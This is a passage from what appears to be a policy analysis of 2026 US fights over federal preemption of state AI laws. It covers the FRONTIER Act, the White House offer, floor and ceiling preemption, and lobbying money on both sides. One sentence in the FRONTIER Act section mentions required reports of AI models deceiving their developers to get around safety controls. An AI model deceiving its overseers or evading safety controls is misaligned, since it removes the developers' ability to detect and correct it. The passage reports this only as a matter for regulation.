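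| Creators | California's requirement that developers summarise their training data | Transparency about catastrophic risk, which is a different subject | Fails |
| Workers | Rules against building AI that discriminates in hiring | Better data on jobs, forecasts and training | Weak |
| Whistleblowers | Protection in California's law for staff who report serious dangers | Protection only for reporting breaches of federal law | Weak |

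Some opponents overlooked the pass in the first row. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a letter in which state legislators told Congress that the draft would override state laws without putting a federal framework in their place. That is wrong about catastrophic risk, for which the draft does provide a federal framework. Bullock thinks the federal rules would be considerably better than the state ones. Illinois, for example, will require audits, but the AI company chooses and pays the auditor, and the state has little capacity to stop auditors competing to be lenient. A federal agency could license auditors and revoke the licences of bad ones.

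Even so, Bullock concluded that the draft would do more harm than good as written. He worried mainly that it would block laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, as the technology becomes more powerful. As a simple fix, he suggested preempting only the state laws on catastrophic risk that the draft replaces, which would apply the alliance's principle strictly. He thought many child-safety advocates would then drop their opposition.

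### Opposition to the draft

More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed the letter against the draft, according to MacKenzie's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI*. A Massachusetts Democrat and an Ohio Republican led it. The signatories included Fiefia, Alex Bores and Brandon Guffey, the South Carolina Republican whom the alliance quoted at its launch.

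The presidents of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union rejected the draft too. In AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, they responded "Hard no" and called the draft a giveaway to the AI industry at workers' expense.

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who had praised Blackburn's bill in April, told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". That is also the principle of the Alliance for a Better Future, a separate organisation, which does not appear to have taken a public position on the draft. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which has a seat on the alliance's policy council, signed the coalition's letter of 18 June, but the alliance did not. Guffey and the centre signed on their own behalf, so their signatures show only that some of those close to the alliance thought the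 draft inadequate.

The draft would have overridden state laws and contained no protection for children, so it was an obvious occasion for the alliance to repeat its founding slogan, "no preemption without protection." The alliance may have kept quiet for ordinary reasons. The draft was not yet a bill, and Blackburn, whom the alliance had just endorsed, was working on a rival proposal.

### The White House offer

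That same month the White House proposed a different bargain. According to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026), it was negotiating with senators over a package that would block state AI regulation for three years in exchange for three federal measures. Blackburn was leading the work on the text, and free-speech groups objected.

The Kids Online Safety Act was one of the three. The alliance had asked for it in April, so this part of the offer mattered a lot to the group. But the Act mainly concerns social media, and it would not replace a chatbot law that a state lost.

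Another was the NO FAKES Act, which would let people act against unauthorised AI copies of their voice or likeness. This would help singers and actors, whom the alliance counts among the creators it defends, but it would not help a novelist whose books a company had used as training data.

The last term was federal age verification. Kelly had praised the age checks in the White House framework, and a national requirement could replace state age-check laws directly. Whether it would protect children from companion chatbots depends on what the law requires once a check identifies a user as a minor. The GUARD Act would bar minors from these chatbots, while another law might only require a milder version for them.

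The three measures did not include the GUARD Act or a right to sue AI companies, though Blackburn's own bill had both. On the strict reading, the offer fails because states would lose laws on AI in return for protections that mostly concern other things. On the looser reading, the decision is closer. Federal statutes stay in force unless Congress sets an end date, so families might gain permanent protections on social media while states lost their power over AI for only three years. An advocate who thought Congress would otherwise pass nothing could reasonably accept, though one who expected AI to change greatly in those three years should probably refuse.

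The alliance does not appear to have commented publicly on this offer either. Opposing it would have meant opposing Blackburn, and would have been hard while the alliance was asking for one of the offer's three parts. No such package had become law by early December.

### Executive orders and voluntary promises

The administration also acted without Congress. Days before the June draft appeared, Trump signed an executive order under which federal agencies would review new advanced models if their developers agreed. Bullock describes a programme led by the National Security Agency to test whether a model could help carry out cyberattacks. On 12 June the government went beyond voluntary measures, using export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw a new model, Fable 5, from public use. Bullock saw this as a reason for Congress to write proper rules, since officials had improvised with powers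 not designed for AI.

In September several large AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump. Six of them have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

Neither the voluntary accord nor the presidential order would count as "protection" under the alliance's slogan, except perhaps against the dangers of the most advanced models. A company can leave the accord, and a president can revoke the order. Neither gives parents any new right, and an auditor who checks a company's internal controls may never look at how its chatbot talks to a 13-year-old. If supporters of preemption cite the accord as the federal safeguard offered in return for overriding state laws, the alliance should object on its own principle.

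Other executive actions push towards overriding state laws without adding any protections. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law implicitly overrides a state law such as Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission had no power to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado had already replaced its law with a weaker one in May, after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued but before any court had ruled. That is some evidence for the coalition's warning that a lawsuit can achieve its aim without winning in court, although businesses in Colorado had been complaining about the law since 2024.

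The December 2025 order has otherwise achieved less than its supporters hoped. A commentator who favours preemption, writing for the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), complained in June that the Commerce Department had still not published its list of "onerous" state laws. Until it did, the Federal Communications Commission could not start its own part of the order.

### Ceilings and floors

Obernolte and Trahan responded to some of their critics on 23 July with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported that the bill turned one part of the draft into formal legislation. It would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill expressly preserves state protections for minors, general laws, and rules for companies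 that deploy AI.

The FRONTIER Act comes much closer to passing the alliance's test, because it regulates the same matters that it would stop states from regulating. Developers would have to report stolen models, loss of control, and cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). But the government would have 180 days to write the main rules, so if preemption began at once, there could be a gap of at least six months. Fiefia also objected to the bill's three-year limit on state action, saying at the December debate that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

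On 19 November Trahan proposed a larger change, which she called "floor preemption". A federal floor overrides weaker state laws but allows stronger ones, while a federal ceiling bars states from going beyond the federal rule. For example, if Congress required chatbots to remind children every three hours that they are not talking to a human, a state could still require hourly reminders under a floor but not under a ceiling.

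A federal floor would almost always meet the alliance's test, since nobody would lose any protection. But it would give companies little of the uniformity they want from preemption, so they would have less reason to support the rest of the bill. Someone would also have to decide which law is more protective. A state law that requires identity documents from every user may protect children better but privacy worse than one that forbids companies to collect them. Alan Butler of EPIC argued at the debate that Congress should match the strongest state protections and let courts settle any direct conflicts in the usual way. Schruers wanted one standard that companies could follow in all 50 states.

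The alliance has not said publicly whether it prefers a federal floor or a ceiling. Its commitment to "federalism and subsidiarity" fits a floor, which would let states pass stricter laws. But when Kelly and Estes endorsed Blackburn's bill, they wrote of "a national standard worth passing", which suggests the alliance could accept a ceiling if it were high enough.

By early December Congress had passed none of these proposals. In September some House Democrats had urged the Speaker to delay a recess until members passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced and was still pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee. Like the GUARD Act, it will lapse unless it passes before the session ends in January.

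Democrats will then control both chambers, according to Lawfare's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. This makes a broad ban on state laws less likely. But any bill would still have to survive the veto of a president who prefers light regulation, as Londono (2026) pointed out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute. A law therefore needs something for both sides. The alliance could be useful in negotiations because it is friendly to Trump and shares several aims with Democrats. To be useful, though, it would have to say which state laws it would give up and what it would want in return.

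### Money and methods

The alliance spends relatively little in this contest. The table compares it with the main groups on either side, using figures from different points in 2025 and 2026.

| Group | Money | Main methods |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | More than $75 million raised by June 2026 | Super PACs that support or attack candidates in both parties |
| Build American AI, its nonprofit arm | $10 million campaign announced in November 2025 | Advertising and letters to Congress |
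| Public First Action | More than $80 million raised | Advocacy, with linked PACs for Republicans, Democrats and both |
| Public First Action's conservative project | $15 million | Winning over Republicans and other conservatives |
| Humans First | Unclear | Appeals to Trump's supporters |
| The alliance | At least $10 million planned for 2026 | Lobbying, parents' testimony, advertising and Senate races |

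Leading the Future's main backers are Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*. Leading the Future had spent $23.5 million on dozens of races by June. It also paid for a group supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, where Ron DeSantis had fought for chatbot rules. Build American AI works more on legislation than on elections, and its director signed both free-market letters to Congress.

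Their chief opponent, Public First Action, has roughly as much money. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* reported that $20 million of the total came from Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI that favours more regulation. PACs linked to the group had spent $16.6 million on congressional races by June. AI companies or their investors therefore pay for much of both sides. Kelly was right at the launch that technology companies were spending heavily on politics, but did not mention that some of the money supports safeguards.

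More than $15 million went into messages for and against Bores before his June primary in New York. Molly White, who also tracked the alliance's election spending, told Michigan Public that one new member of Congress would have little influence on AI law. She thought the spending was really meant to show other politicians what happens to those who take a side. The alliance spent roughly $2 million across four Senate races, which was too little to make that kind of threat.

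OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia also spent a combined $50.9 million lobbying Congress in 2025, about five times the minimum the alliance planned to spend on everything in 2026. The companies lobby on many subjects besides AI safeguards, so the comparison exaggerates the gap.

Public First Action's conservative project is probably the most important of these groups for the alliance's future. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*, reported its launch on 17 July. The project aims to raise support for AI safeguards among the same Republicans the alliance wants to persuade, with one and a half times the alliance's minimum budget. Their terms for preemption are also similar. When Anthropic announced its donation to Public First Action, it said the nonprofit opposed freezing state progress "without adequate federal safeguards", which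 is nearly the alliance's slogan. The project could make the alliance's work easier or take over its role. It also raises the damaging question of who is paying for conservative support for AI rules.

### The accusation about effective-altruist donors

Critics accuse some conservative AI safety groups of being fronts for donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and time. Many of its members think advanced AI threatens human survival. The accusation is serious on the right because the best-known donor, Dustin Moskovitz, has given large sums to Democrats. Republican legislators who believe the accusation might dismiss a parent's testimony as part of a left-wing campaign.

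Humans First has the best-documented connection, because the Washington Examiner reports that it grew out of a project Moskovitz's foundation had helped to fund. Amy Kremer's denial that she took money from him could also be true, since the project may have become independent after receiving that funding. To call Humans First a front, a critic would also have to show that the donors control what it does or that it hides their support.

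Public First Action has a more open connection, through a public donation from Anthropic, in which Moskovitz was an early investor. Because Anthropic has a stake in the law, the donation raises the ordinary question of commercial influence, but it is not evidence of a secret effective-altruist project. The same question applies just as much to Leading the Future.

Nobody appears to have shown that effective-altruist donors fund or control the Alliance for a Better Future. Its leaders came from Republican government, children's online safety and social conservative institutions, and Kelly has publicly mocked "doomerism", the view that critics usually attribute to effective altruists. Blackburn's list of supporters includes the alliance alongside Americans for Responsible Innovation and the AI Policy Network, which are more concerned with catastrophic risk, but the list is very weak evidence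 of who funds any of them because it also includes the Motion Picture Association and Concerned Women for America.

The alliance could settle the matter by naming its main donors. If it doesn't, tax filings may help, because private foundations have to list the organisations they support. The filings would not reveal gifts from individuals, and those for 2026 will mostly appear in 2027, possibly after Congress has decided whether to override the states.
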